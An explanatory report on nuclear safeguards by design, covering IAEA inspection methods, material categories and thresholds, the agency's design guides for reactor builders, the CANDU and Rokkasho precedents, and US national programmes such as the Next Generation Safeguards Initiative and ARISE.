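# Designing nuclear facilities for safeguards, security and safety from the start, and whether AI chips and data centres could be designed the same way

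## Nuclear material, inspections and how a plant is designed

Nuclear safeguards are the technical measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not use civil nuclear material or plants to make weapons. The agency was founded in 1957 and carried out its first field inspection in 1962. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, counts 192 states in which it now applies safeguards. For most of that history, engineers designed a plant first, and the inspectors' cameras, seals and cabling went in afterwards. Safeguards by design means planning for safeguards from the earliest sketches, alongside protection against accidents and theft. More recently, AI governance researchers have asked whether AI chips and data centres could be designed the same way.

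### Materials that can make a nuclear explosive

A nuclear explosive needs fissile atoms, which split when a neutron of any energy hits them. Uranium-235 is the only fissile isotope found in nature in useful amounts (isotopes are variants of an element that differ in mass). It makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction by itself.

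Enrichment is one way round this. A conversion plant turns uranium concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when warmed. An enrichment plant then separates the isotopes into a stream richer in uranium-235 and a depleted remainder. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 as low enriched, and uranium with 20% or more as high enriched. Most power reactors run on fuel with a few per cent uranium-235, but the machines used to enrich it can, with some rearrangement, go past 20%.

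The other way is to use a reactor. When uranium-238 in the fuel captures a neutron, it decays in two steps into plutonium-239, which is fissile. Every reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel therefore makes plutonium, even if that isn't its purpose. The spent fuel contains this plutonium along with intensely radioactive fission products, and reprocessing separates the two. In a reactor, thorium similarly turns into uranium-233, which is also fissile.

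The IAEA therefore divides nuclear material into two categories, which determine how intensively it inspects. "Direct use" material could go into an explosive without further enrichment or further time in a reactor. This category includes plutonium, high enriched uranium and uranium-233. It also includes plutonium still inside spent fuel, although the fission products make it slower to use. Natural uranium, low enriched uranium and thorium are "indirect use" material. Plutonium counts as direct use whatever its quality, unless 80% or more of it is the isotope plutonium-238.

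### Accident, thief, host state

Safety, security and safeguards at a nuclear plant address different threats. Safety engineers worry about accidents, such as a pump failing, an earthquake cracking a pipe, or radiation reaching workers or neighbours. Security officers worry about people who want to steal material or wreck the plant, and about employees who might help them. Safeguards inspectors worry about the government of the country where the plant is located.

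In safeguards, the host state is the suspect, whereas in safety and security the owner, the regulator and the police are all on the defending side. The plant's owner is also suspect, because the state either owns the plant or can give the owner orders. The suspected party therefore keeps the accounts, supplies the drawings and unlocks the doors. Fences and guards don't help, since the guards could let a lorry carrying nuclear material leave.

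The IAEA glossary lists ways to hide a theft of this kind, most of which only someone in charge could use. An operator could falsify records or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies. A state could borrow material from another of its plants for the duration of an inspection, or obstruct the inspectors.

The possibility of cheating is a working assumption for every state, friendly or hostile. When IAEA analysts map the routes by which a state could acquire weapons material, they consider what is technically plausible and don't judge the state's intentions. They look for diversion, which is the removal of declared material; misuse, which is undeclared production at a declared plant, such as secretly irradiating uranium targets in a reactor to make plutonium; and material and plants that the state never declared. A route can combine these if, for example, a state diverts spent fuel, reprocesses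 it secretly in a declared facility, and makes the metal at a secret site. A plant's designer can do a good deal about diversion and misuse at that plant, but very little about a secret site elsewhere. Design also gives inspectors little help with breakout, where a state openly abandons its commitment not to build weapons, because inspectors can report the breach but the state is no longer hiding it.

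Mayhew observes in *Safeguards by Design and Advanced Reactors* that designers of new reactors tend to put safety first, security next and safeguards last. This order is understandable, because an accident or a theft would hurt the operator directly, whereas the operator's own government would presumably be behind any diversion. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Nuclear Reactors* notes that the agency's safety requirements nevertheless oblige designers to integrate all three "so that they do not compromise one another".

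### Three kinds of agreement

The IAEA may inspect a state only under an agreement with that state, and what it may look at depends on which of three kinds of agreement the state has signed.

Most states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, including material they have failed to declare. Many of these states have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access. Where both are in force, the agency can try to reach the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use, though this takes a lot of evidence. The EU (2026), commenting on the IAEA's results for 2025, put the number of states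 with that conclusion at 75, with the evaluation still unfinished for another 63.

India, Israel and Pakistan have item-specific agreements, according to the IAEA. These cover only the listed material, equipment or plants, often ones that a foreign supplier provided on condition of inspection. They do not give inspectors the right to check an unlisted reactor.

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have voluntary offer agreements. These five are nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, meaning that each had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty does not require them to accept safeguards, because safeguards verify a promise to do without nuclear weapons and these five made no such promise. They volunteered some access, partly to answer the complaint that inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.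 Each offers a list of civil facilities, and the IAEA picks some of them to inspect.

This gap matters for plant design because many small modular reactors (low-output reactors built largely in factories) are being developed in nuclear-weapon states. Some would leave the factory with the fuel already sealed in the core. Mayhew points out that the exporting state has no duty to let the IAEA verify that fuel before it ships, while the importing state must place it under full safeguards on arrival. Inspectors could then receive a sealed reactor vessel without ever having seen the fuel inside.

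### How much material matters

Inspectors cannot account for every gram, so the IAEA plans its work around the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made. It also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
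|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as oxide or another unirradiated compound; 1–3 months in irradiated fuel |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | as for plutonium |
| High enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | as for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 t of natural uranium, or 20 t of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 t | 3–12 months |

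In its conversion times, the IAEA pessimistically assumes that the state has already built and tested its workshops and finished every non-nuclear part of the weapon. But the conversion times do not include the time needed for transport and final assembly.

The significant quantity includes an allowance for losses in processing, so it is not the minimum needed for a bomb, although people often describe it that way (Moore, 2025, *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*). Other bodies choose other figures. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's number, because it assumes a different adversary. A state might therefore make a weapon from less than one significant quantity, which Moore considers arguably a hole in the system. Moore also estimates that halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, and that the agency's member states would fight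 over the cost. That estimate is probably too simple. The IAEA bases the urgency of detection on conversion time, which would not change, so a lower threshold would also require finer measurement. The significant quantity is best read as a planning unit for inspections, chosen partly with the budget in mind.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had roughly 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the American strikes of June 2025, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites* (2026). That amount contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

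### Counting, measuring and watching

Safeguards begin with the operator's records of its nuclear material. The operator divides the plant into material balance areas, zones where it can determine what enters, what leaves and what is present at stocktaking. Inspectors then check the records against the material. At a typical light water reactor (the most common kind, cooled by ordinary water), inspectors take stock at the fresh fuel store, the core and the spent fuel pond. They also check fuel as it moves between these places and into or out of the plant.

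How difficult this is depends mostly on the form of the material. Fuel assemblies, sealed and numbered, are *item* material. Inspectors can count them, read the numbers, and take radiation readings to make sure that an assembly is not a dummy. If the books list one more assembly than the pond contains, somebody has to explain where it went, and no statistics will settle the matter. (Even here there is a catch. Some reactors have equipment for replacing single fuel pins, and once an operator can open an assembly, counting assemblies no longer proves that their contents are intact.)

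Powders, liquids and gases are *bulk* material, which operators handle in enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants. Inspectors can't count bulk material as separate items, so they have to weigh, sample and analyse it, and every measurement carries an error. Some material also clings to pipes and filters, where operators can only estimate it. The books and the measurements therefore almost never agree exactly, and the difference is called *material unaccounted for*. A thief could try to conceal a theft within this difference by taking a little at a time over a year, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. Abrupt diversion, the removal of a whole significant quantity at once, is easier to notice but leaves less time to react.

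Measuring everything again at each visit would be impractical, so inspectors try to preserve the knowledge they already have. After verifying a container of spent fuel, they close it with a seal that shows any tampering. They also put cameras over the spent fuel pond and the reactor hall, and rely on thick walls with few openings to limit the ways material could be taken out. If the seals are intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, the earlier measurement remains valid. The IAEA calls this unbroken assurance *continuity of knowledge*. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

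Continuity of knowledge is also easy to lose. Iran suspended cooperation after the attacks of June 2025, and a year later the IAEA (2026) had still not been able to verify the country's high enriched uranium. The Washington Examiner's *IAEA’s inability to enter Iran blocks oversight of nuclear program* quotes the agency on its "loss of continuity of knowledge" at the damaged sites. Camera footage cannot restore that knowledge afterwards, so inspectors would have to find the material and measure it again.

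### From first sketch to demolition

The IAEA uses *design information* from states to decide where to put cameras and seals. States supply it on a standard questionnaire that covers the plant's layout, the form and quantity of the nuclear material, the routes it takes, and the operator's accounting procedures. Inspectors then check this description against the plant itself. During construction they may photograph the moulds before workers pour the concrete. Later they walk through with the plans, looking for anything the drawings leave out, such as an extra door or a pipe that leads somewhere unexpected. They also check the plant's maximum capacity, because spare capacity could be misused.

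The IAEA's guide for reactor designers divides a project into six stages. In conceptual design, the engineers settle the basic idea of the plant, and the agency can suggest a possible safeguards approach. In basic design, the engineers develop the subsystems, the IAEA can outline the material balance areas and measurement points, and the designer can look for routes by which material could leave unobserved. In final design, the engineers fix the dimensions and equipment and the stakeholders prepare the questionnaire, but by then it is already expensive to move a badly placed wall.

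During construction, inspectors check the building against the drawings, and late changes may need another review in case they block a camera's view. Operation starts with tests, and the first nuclear material to arrive is also used to calibrate the safeguards equipment. During decommissioning, inspections continue even after the reactor is shut down and its fuel removed. The IAEA stops them only once the operator has also removed or disabled the equipment needed to restart the reactor.

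Under the original Code 3.1 of the arrangements that accompany a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state had to give the IAEA a plant's design information at least 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant. By then, a large reactor would be more or less complete. Inspectors could study it and add their equipment where it would fit, but they could hardly ask for a different layout. In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a modified Code 3.1, which requires states to report a new facility as soon as they decide to build it or to authorise its construction, whichever comes first, and to provide more detail as the design matures.

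This moved the deadline years earlier, but design work still begins before it. A design normally exists by the time anyone decides to build, and the IAEA cites experience from large engineering projects that as much as 70% of design and construction costs may be committed by the end of conceptual design. Designers may talk to the agency before the deadline, but the rule does not require them to. The duty also falls on the state where the plant will be built. If that state orders a finished reactor from a company in a nuclear-weapon state, the designers have no obligation to the IAEA under a comprehensive agreement, and the government that does have one may not yet have the drawings. Mayhew asks who should supply the early design information in such a sale and finds no settled answer.

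## What safeguards by design means and what it asks of a designer

The IAEA defines safeguards by design as the process of considering international safeguards in every phase of a nuclear facility's life, from the first concept through construction and operation to decommissioning, including any modifications. This wording dates from the agency's 2014 guide for reactor designers and has hardly changed since. It describes a way of running a project, which depends on engineers considering inspectors' needs while they can still change the design.

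In 2014 the IAEA gave safeguards by design two aims: to avoid expensive retrofits and redesigns, and to make inspections more effective and efficient. Its *International Safeguards in the Design of Fuel Fabrication Plants* (2017) listed five. Safeguards should not interfere with construction and operation, force retrofits, or endanger a plant's licence through late design changes. They should also take less effort from the operator, the state and the agency, and be effective. Effectiveness comes last on that list and also in *International Safeguards in the Design of Radioactive Waste Management Programmes* (2025). Vendors and engineers are free to ignore the guides, so it makes sense to begin with the benefits to their budgets and schedules. But a feature that saves a utility some inspection days won't always stop a government from hiding a theft, and presenting the aims this way blurs that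 difference a little.

### A dialogue, with no specifications

Safeguards by design is voluntary. The guides have no legal status and add no requirements to those in a safeguards agreement. *Supporting Nuclear Growth Through Safeguards by Design* (Poirier, Whitlock and colleagues) points out that the state's duty to provide design information does not extend to the designer or the vendor. A government can write parts of the guidance into its own regulations, but otherwise the IAEA can only encourage its use. *Safeguards by Design for SMRs* (Mayhew, 2024) notes that many developers of advanced reactors are new to safeguards and often unaware of the requirements. The few who approach the agency often want its "seal of approval" to make their designs easier to sell.

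The IAEA calls safeguards by design "a dialogue, not a set of specifications". One reason the agency doesn't write specifications is that it tailors safeguards to each state, depending on what other nuclear plants and skills the country has, so the same reactor could end up with different equipment in two countries. Another is that there is little to specify early on, since nobody can decide exactly where a camera goes before the room has a layout. The agency can still tell the designer that there will be a camera, that it will need light and power, and that no crane should park in front of it, and then discuss dimensions later.

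### Late equipment and proliferation resistance

The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Facilities for Long Term Spent Fuel* warns against confusing safeguards by design with the design of an effective safeguards approach, which means choosing the seals, cameras, measurements and visits for a particular plant. Specialists can work out an excellent approach for a finished building, but they can no longer change its layout.

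Proliferation resistance is the characteristic of a nuclear energy system that impedes diversion, undeclared production or misuse by the host state. It is a property of the plant and its fuel, whether or not the designer consulted inspectors, and it can make inspection harder. For example, some small reactors would run for many years on a sealed core. According to the IAEA's reactor guide, this makes it much more difficult to remove fuel or misuse the reactor. But it also prevents inspectors from checking the core's contents when it is open, as they traditionally do about once a year.

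Safeguards by design and proliferation resistance overlap in *safeguardability*, the ease with which inspectors can verify a plant effectively at acceptable cost. *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design* (Whitlock, 2024) gives wall brackets, conduits and sealing points for IAEA equipment as the simplest applications. More ambitious ones also add proliferation resistance by changing the layout, the containers, or the form and flow of the nuclear material so that diversion becomes technically harder.

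The reactor guide reprints a questionnaire from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, which designers can use to compare a new plant with one that the agency already knows how to safeguard. They check whether the new design opens another route for taking material out or removes a barrier, and whether the operator could misuse the plant in a new way. They also check whether stocktaking would become slower or less accurate, and whether inspectors would find it harder to check the building against the drawings, perhaps because commercial secrets keep them out of a room. The exercise takes very little effort for a copy of a standard reactor, but a novel design may justify hiring a safeguards expert.

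### The guides

The IAEA's *Design Measures to Facilitate Implementation of Safeguards* (1999) gave designers guidelines for future water-cooled reactors. The agency's current series of guidance for designers began with *International Safeguards in Nuclear Facility Design and Construction* (2013), a 22-page general introduction. Later volumes covered reactors (2014), fuel fabrication and uranium conversion (2017), long-term spent fuel management (2018), and reprocessing and enrichment (2019). The eighth volume, on radioactive waste, came out in February 2025.

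The advice differs considerably between types of plant. The reactor guide is largely about sightlines, seals and cables, because the fuel comes in countable assemblies. It has short passages on pebble-bed and molten-salt reactors, where counting is difficult or impossible. Fuel fabrication plants handle powder, so more of their guide concerns measurement, the flow of material and the boundaries of material balance areas. The spent fuel guide also covers encapsulation plants and underground repositories.

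The waste guide covers when safeguards can stop. Whitlock gives a hypothetical case in which a fuel fabricator plans to demolish an old building. The plan satisfies the safety rules, but the waste would still contain enough uranium for the IAEA to keep inspecting it indefinitely, which the company hoped to avoid. Because the company asks in time, it can change the process to leave less uranium in the waste and let inspectors measure the concentration. "Design" in this series therefore covers more than the design of new buildings.

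### Who does what at each stage

The reactor guide assigns tasks to everyone involved in a project. The state's safeguards authority, usually a nuclear regulator or another government office, is the IAEA's official contact throughout.

| Stage | Designer and operator | State authority | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual design | Make the design known early; look for safeguards problems with the IAEA | Connects the designer with the IAEA; joins or observes the talks | Studies how the plant would run; suggests possible measures |
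| Basic design | Check that instruments will have space, power and cable routes; look for unmonitored ways to remove material | Remains the official contact | Drafts material balance areas and measurement points |
| Final design | Review the detailed drawings; help prepare the design information questionnaire | Submits the design information | Checks with the others that its equipment can do the job |
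| Construction | Assess whether any change weakens safeguards | Reports relevant changes | Compares the building with the drawings; checks the installed equipment |
| Operation | Start up and test the plant; keep the drawings current | Sends reports and updated design information | Puts its instruments into service; calibrates them with the first nuclear material |
| Decommissioning | Remove nuclear material; remove or disable essential equipment | Reports the changes | Verifies the removal; ends safeguards |

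Most projects are less orderly than the table. If the designer and the operator are in different countries, each may answer to a different safeguards authority. Once the customer has chosen a site, the authority in the site's country becomes the official contact, although the designer may have spent years talking to another one. Staff also leave during such long projects, and the finished plant may differ from both the original design and the later drawings. The IAEA therefore recommends a safeguards dossier, a single file that everyone shares.

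Designers can also help inspectors confirm that a plant has shut down at the end of its life, by listing the equipment it cannot run without. Inspectors look for these items during construction, and decades later they use the same list to decide whether the plant can no longer run. Whoever is running the site by then is unlikely to give them a better list.

The IAEA cannot compel a designer to take part, so it turns to customers and regulators, who can. Its website advises customers to include safeguards in procurement and regulators to require them in reviews before licensing. In another of Whitlock's hypothetical cases, a utility puts safeguards into its call for bids for a dry store for spent fuel. The winning supplier offers containers that inspectors can seal easily, with one seal to show that nobody has moved the container. Some designers come forward themselves. The Korea Atomic Energy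 Research Institute has announced that its SMART100 is set to be the first small modular reactor to have a formal Safeguards Technical Report submitted to the IAEA, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korea to submit safeguards report for SMR design*.

### A light water reactor, feature by feature

The reactor guide's main example is a large light water reactor that burns low enriched uranium. Fuel arrives at a fresh fuel store, spends a few years in the core, passes through a transfer canal into a pond, and eventually leaves in a heavy cask. The main worries are that the state swaps spent fuel assemblies for dummies or secretly irradiates uranium targets in or near the core. Most of the features the guide recommends help inspectors notice one of these schemes.

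The core is the easiest part to watch, because the operator has to shut the reactor down to reach the fuel. Most reactors under safeguards run for 12 to 18 months at a time. After each refuelling an inspector seals the core, and if the seal is intact at the next shutdown, the inspectors can conclude that nobody has opened it. The IAEA usually prefers to run the seal's wire through several points on the missile shield (a heavy cover above the reactor) or on the slab over it, rather than attach it to the vessel itself. The designer has to provide attachment points that nobody can remove without breaking the wire. With an ordinary bolted bracket, a state could undo the bolts, lift the shield and put everything back without breaking the seal. The seal also has to be within an inspector's reach and out of the way of maintenance crews. If a worker breaks it by accident, the inspectors lose continuity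 of knowledge and may have to verify the core again.

When the vessel is open, inspectors count the assemblies and read their numbers. This takes clear water and underwater lighting. Cameras also cover the open vessel, and an inspector may add a temporary one in case another fails.

Inspectors can identify spent fuel in the pond to some extent by the light it produces. Its radiation drives electrons through the water faster than light travels in water, which produces a faint blue and ultraviolet light called the *Cherenkov glow*. A steel dummy produces no such light of its own. An inspector stands on the bridge crane over the pond and examines the assemblies one by one through a viewing device, without moving the fuel.

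The method works only from directly above, so the IAEA recommends racks in a single layer, with no overhang and with every assembly's number visible from the top. If the operator stacks fuel in two layers to save space, the upper assemblies hide the lower ones, so inspectors must verify and seal the lower layer before the upper layer goes on. If they later lose confidence in the seal, the operator has to move the upper layer, which takes crane time and requires more handling of highly radioactive fuel.

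The water must also be clear to ultraviolet as well as visible light, and its surface must be calm. The room's lamps should not shine at the wavelengths that the viewing device detects. The route of the pipe that returns cooling water to the pond matters as well, because warm currents above the assemblies distort the view. An engineer can reroute that pipe in an afternoon while it is still a drawing, but rerouting it in an operating plant means working in a pond full of spent fuel.

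Even in an ideal pond, the glow check has limits. Fuel that has cooled for a long time, or that spent little time in the reactor, glows weakly, and the guide recommends having a way to raise such assemblies for another measurement. The guide also treats the glow check on core fuel as a test for gross defects, meaning items missing all or most of their material. An assembly missing only a few pins might well pass. To make up for this weakness, the layout should place any station where workers take assemblies apart on a fixed route that IAEA instruments monitor.

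Every door, hatch or canal large enough for fuel needs a seal or a camera, so fewer openings mean less equipment and fewer recordings to review. In some plants, the agency has to install several cameras where one might have been enough, because of how the internal components are arranged. The canal gate should take a seal that shows when somebody has opened it. The guide also advises designers to plan the fuel routes so that cameras and monitors can clearly distinguish routine fuel transfers from other work with fuel, and fuel from everything else. Otherwise, an innocent movement of machinery may look like a cask leaving with fuel, and an inspector has to investigate. The IAEA's list for the pond also includes making an undeclared cask harder to hide.

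A similar approach applies to the fresh fuel store. If inspectors can verify and seal one group of assemblies at a time, they don't have to break the seals on older stock when new fuel arrives. With a poor layout, they might have to check the same fuel again after each delivery.

All this equipment needs space, reliable power and a way to send out data. The IAEA thinks that planning for these needs may bring the biggest benefit of all, especially where cables have to pass through the containment. The agency normally puts the sensor inside and the electronics outside, where its technicians can reach them. The cables then need a hole in a thick wall that also has to contain an accident, and it is far easier to build the hole in than to drill it afterwards. The guide also calls for a lockable room for the electronics, with some spare space because the equipment will change several times during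 the plant's life. Without backup power, a blackout can stop the cameras and break continuity of knowledge. Labels on cables and switches, in English and the operators' own language, prevent maintenance workers from turning off the wrong switch.

The IAEA estimates that early planning can keep the cost of safeguards as low as 0.1% of a plant's capital cost. The guide's list of features comes from long experience, and most of it seems sound. But the guide gives no figures for how many inspection days each feature saves, so apart from the advice to put the cabling first, it offers little help to a designer who can afford only half of them.

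### The CANDU precedent

The name is fairly new, but engineers were doing something like safeguards by design in the 1970s. The best example is the CANDU, a Canadian heavy-water reactor that runs on short fuel bundles, which operators replace while the reactor is running.

Inspectors at a CANDU lack the main advantage they have at a light water reactor. *Operational Transparency* (Whitlock and Trask, 2011) explains that anyone who wanted to reach the core of a pressurised water reactor between refuellings would have to shut it down, and outsiders would notice. At a CANDU, irradiated fuel routinely comes out every day. Sealing the core for a year would therefore be useless, and inspectors can't reach the discharged fuel until it arrives in the pond.

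Canada began working with the IAEA on this problem in 1978, and the resulting instruments became part of the standard design. *Core Discharge Monitor Machine Learning Algorithm For Candus With Fuel Separator Method* (Alessandrello, Mingrone and Bertl, 2021) describes the two main ones. A core discharge monitor uses radiation sensors to count the bundles that leave the core, and a bundle counter counts those that reach the pond. If ten bundles leave and nine arrive, the operator has to explain the difference. Cameras and further radiation monitors watch the rest of the route, and the bundles in the pond sit in stacked frames under seal.

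These instruments depend on early design more than most. Casterton, Ellacott and Kent stress in *Safeguards-by-design* (2010) that some of them sit inside the containment, so designers have to reserve space before they settle the layout. The design of the fuel-handling machinery also strongly affects what safeguards cost and how well they work, as Stirling, Allen and Shorey write in *Spent Fuel Bundle Counters for the IAEA Safeguards Program*. Safeguards by design made it practical to verify the CANDU reactor, which would otherwise have been very awkward. Whitlock and Trask judged CANDU safeguards to be more advanced than those at other commercial reactors, but also more expensive for the IAEA, which had to verify fuel movements every day as well as frequent transfers to dry storage.

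Canada has also needed retrofits, despite designing for safeguards early. In recent years the IAEA decided to rely more on installed equipment to track spent fuel as operators move it into dry storage, partly to replace some of the roughly 30 unannounced inspections a year that these transfers involve. Kanasewich, in *Canada’s Experience with Safeguards-By-Design (SBD) for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)*, expects the installation to take five years and cost several million dollars. Canada's 19 operating CANDUs entered service over about two decades, and each site has its own modifications, so the equipment, cost and schedule vary by site. The agency, the regulator and the operators have to negotiate who pays.

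Kanasewich, who works for the Canadian regulator, takes this as an argument for designing safeguards into new reactors, and it partly supports that argument. Several million dollars spread over 19 reactors is a few hundred thousand each, which is not much for a nuclear plant. The five years and the negotiations seem a bigger burden than the money. It's unclear how much of this a designer in the 1970s could have avoided, since the IAEA's methods changed in ways nobody could have planned for in detail. But the designer could have left spare cable routes and room for more instruments, which is probably why the newer guides emphasise flexibility so much.

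Whitlock and Trask suggested that safeguards make more use of the data a CANDU plant's computers already record, including the position of the refuelling machines and hundreds of readings from the core. IAEA software could use these to predict which refuelling operations should be taking place and compare the prediction with data from the machines and discharge monitors. Because the data would come from the operator's own instruments, in the country under inspection, they could be falsified. Whitlock and Trask argued that so many connected readings would be hard to fake consistently, and that each sensor could add a signature and a time stamp to its signal to show that nobody had recorded the data earlier or substituted another source.

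Whitlock also cites the Rokkasho plant in Japan, the first commercial-scale reprocessing plant in a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. From the late 1980s, the IAEA, the operator and the Japanese authorities developed the plant's safeguards alongside its design and construction, including unattended systems for monitoring and sampling and some equipment that the operator and inspectors share. As with the CANDU, the parties had a strong reason to start early, because the usual methods would not have worked. The IAEA can safeguard an ordinary light water reactor tolerably well even when safeguards are added later, so its designer has much less reason to involve the agency early.

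## National programmes for safeguards by design

Since the IAEA can't compel designers to take part, governments have had to do much of the persuading. The United States started the Next Generation Safeguards Initiative in 2008 and has continued some version of it since. South Korea seems to have gone further than any other country in the IAEA's voluntary process, with a small reactor called SMART100. Both efforts have produced guides, reports and trained people, but examples of reactors whose designs they changed are much harder to find.

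### The Next Generation Safeguards Initiative

The initiative grew out of a year-long study by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation. NNSA's summary, *International Safeguards*, describes an IAEA inspectorate that was falling behind. Over 25 years, safeguards had come to cover more than three times as many plants and six times as much high enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The IAEA's regular safeguards budget had stayed roughly flat in real terms, apart from one increase, and many senior inspectors were close to retirement. NNSA also expected a wave of new plants. Some would enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or make fuel, which adds far more to the IAEA's accounting costs than running reactors does.

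Early design was a small part of the proposed remedy. The summary lists it among technologies to develop, in the form of computer models that would help engineers fit safeguards into new plants. According to NNSA's *Next Generation Safeguards Initiative*, it then became one topic within one of five sub-programmes. The other four dealt with policy, help for foreign governments, measuring instruments and the training of new specialists. Bellona, an environmental group, reported a request of $15 million for the initiative in the 2009 fiscal year, and the Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Budget Sees Some Hikes* (2009) reported a requested increase of another $15 million for 2010. Both requests were for the whole initiative, and plant design probably received a modest share.

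*Safeguards by Design (SBD) for the Next Generation Safeguards Initiative (NGSI)* (DeMuth and Lockwood, 2011) sets out four aims for the design work. Two of them, better inspections and fewer retrofits, match those in the IAEA's 2014 guide. The third is that new plants should meet national and international safeguards requirements. The fourth is that designers should make diversion and misuse technically harder as well as easier to detect, which goes further than the IAEA's aims because it includes some proliferation resistance.

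Experts at four national laboratories collected lessons from earlier projects and from former inspectors, and wrote "model" guides that the IAEA could draw on. Los Alamos produced a general guide in 2009 and one on large light water reactors in 2010, and Oak Ridge drafted one on centrifuge enrichment plants in 2010. NNSA planned three more for 2011, on uranium conversion, research reactors and spent fuel stores. The IAEA's own volumes on reactors and enrichment came out years later, and until then interested designers could read the American guides. The IAEA's reactor guide also includes a questionnaire from Pacific Northwest, one of the four laboratories.

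In December 2010 NNSA hosted about a hundred people from thirteen countries in Washington to discuss guidance for four types of plant. *Final Report of the Third International Meeting on Next Generation Safeguards* (Lockwood, Peranteau and colleagues, 2011) records disagreement over some of the advice. Some members of the enrichment group wanted centrifuge halls to be as small as possible, while others wanted them larger and more open so that inspectors could see more. The group found it easier to recommend labelling pipes and keeping them straight so that less uranium collects in them. The speaker from URENCO, a European enrichment company, said the company would prefer frequent inspections to new, untested monitoring equipment. The participants broadly agreed that safeguards by design was an old idea that nobody had applied systematically, and they asked for real cases in which it had saved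 a company time or money.

According to DeMuth and Lockwood, NNSA's laboratories had already begun talking to the developers of three enrichment plants, a plant in South Carolina for turning surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel, and a planned General Atomics reactor. But the South Carolina plant and one of the enrichment plants, in New Mexico, were under construction, so the main decisions about their layout had been made. The case for taking part was also weaker for reactors than for enrichment. DeMuth and Lockwood told American companies that the IAEA might choose to inspect an enrichment or reprocessing plant in the United States but was unlikely to choose a reactor, so a reactor company had little reason to take part unless it cared about exports.

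### A broad definition and a narrow one

The American programme began with a wider definition of safeguards by design than the IAEA's. *Improving the Safeguardability of Nuclear Facilities* (Bjornard, Bari and colleagues, 2009) defined it as integrating international safeguards with national material control and accountancy, physical protection and safety throughout the design of a plant. National material control is the system the state and operator use to detect when someone has taken material. At a workshop in Vienna in 2008, the IAEA and its guests had limited the definition to international safeguards. The agency has a legal responsibility to verify nuclear material but can only advise on safety and security.

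Bjornard and colleagues argued for the broad version on practical grounds. Inspectors start from the operator's own records, so if those are poor, there is little worth verifying. Material control also overlaps with physical protection, which overlaps with safety. An underground reactor, for instance, may be both safer and harder to attack. American plant owners had also had to make costly security upgrades after the September 2001 attacks, so Bjornard and colleagues wanted future plants to depend less on guards.

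The broad definition makes safeguards by design easier to promote, because it includes requirements that designers must meet anyway. A national regulator can refuse a licence over poor nuclear material accountancy or weak physical protection, but the IAEA has no such power. An engineer who is already changing a building's layout to satisfy the regulator can make room for IAEA cameras at the same time.

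However, the broad definition can hide a failure to do anything about the host state. A company might rearrange its plant so that ten guards can do the work of twenty. That would count as a success under the broad definition, even though it does not help an IAEA inspector tell whether the government has removed fuel. When a programme claims to have improved a design, it therefore matters whether the change helps prevent theft or helps inspectors detect diversion by the state.

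NNSA soon adopted the narrower wording. Speakers at the 2010 meeting used or accepted the IAEA's definition, and NNSA's fact sheet on the initiative uses it. *Nuclear Nexus*, NNSA's current website for industry, describes safeguards by design purely as a voluntary way to make IAEA safeguards easier to apply. But the broader idea survives in NNSA's services, which still include help with safeguards and security together.

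### From the initiative to the current programmes

NNSA seems to have gradually stopped using the initiative's name without formally ending the initiative. The name still appears in the contents of NNSA's *Introduction to International Safeguards* (2017), under its Office of International Nuclear Safeguards. That office now works with reactor companies through its Advanced Reactor International Safeguards Engagement (ARISE) programme. According to NNSA's *ARISE Fact Sheet* (2023), NNSA specialists assess the proliferation risks of particular designs, suggest features that would reduce them, and develop safeguards approaches for individual plants. They usually do this under non-disclosure agreements. NNSA also encourages companies to talk to the IAEA early and often, and offers to prepare them for those meetings.

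A second NNSA programme, INSTAR, offers similar partnerships on security (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Event Organizers*). The Energy Department's Office of Nuclear Energy runs a third programme, for advanced reactors, which began in 2020 according to Sandia National Laboratories (2021). It helps companies meet American rules on accountancy and physical protection, and its research includes remote operation and the cybersecurity of suppliers (Sandia National Laboratories, *Advanced Reactor Safeguards and Security*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses plants in the United States, while NNSA advises on the rules for selling them abroad (GAIN, *Nuclear Safeguards*). A company that wants to build plants at home and export them therefore has to deal with several offices.

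Much of the visible activity is training. NNSA held a joint safeguards and security workshop at Argonne National Laboratory in September 2025 and advertised a four-day successor for 2026, with an optional extra day on cybersecurity (*Learn more about Nonproliferation*). *Safeguards and Security by Design for A SMRs at Argonne* (Gariazzo, 2026) also lists hands-on courses for designers, one on safeguards in October 2026 and one on nuclear security planned for March 2027.

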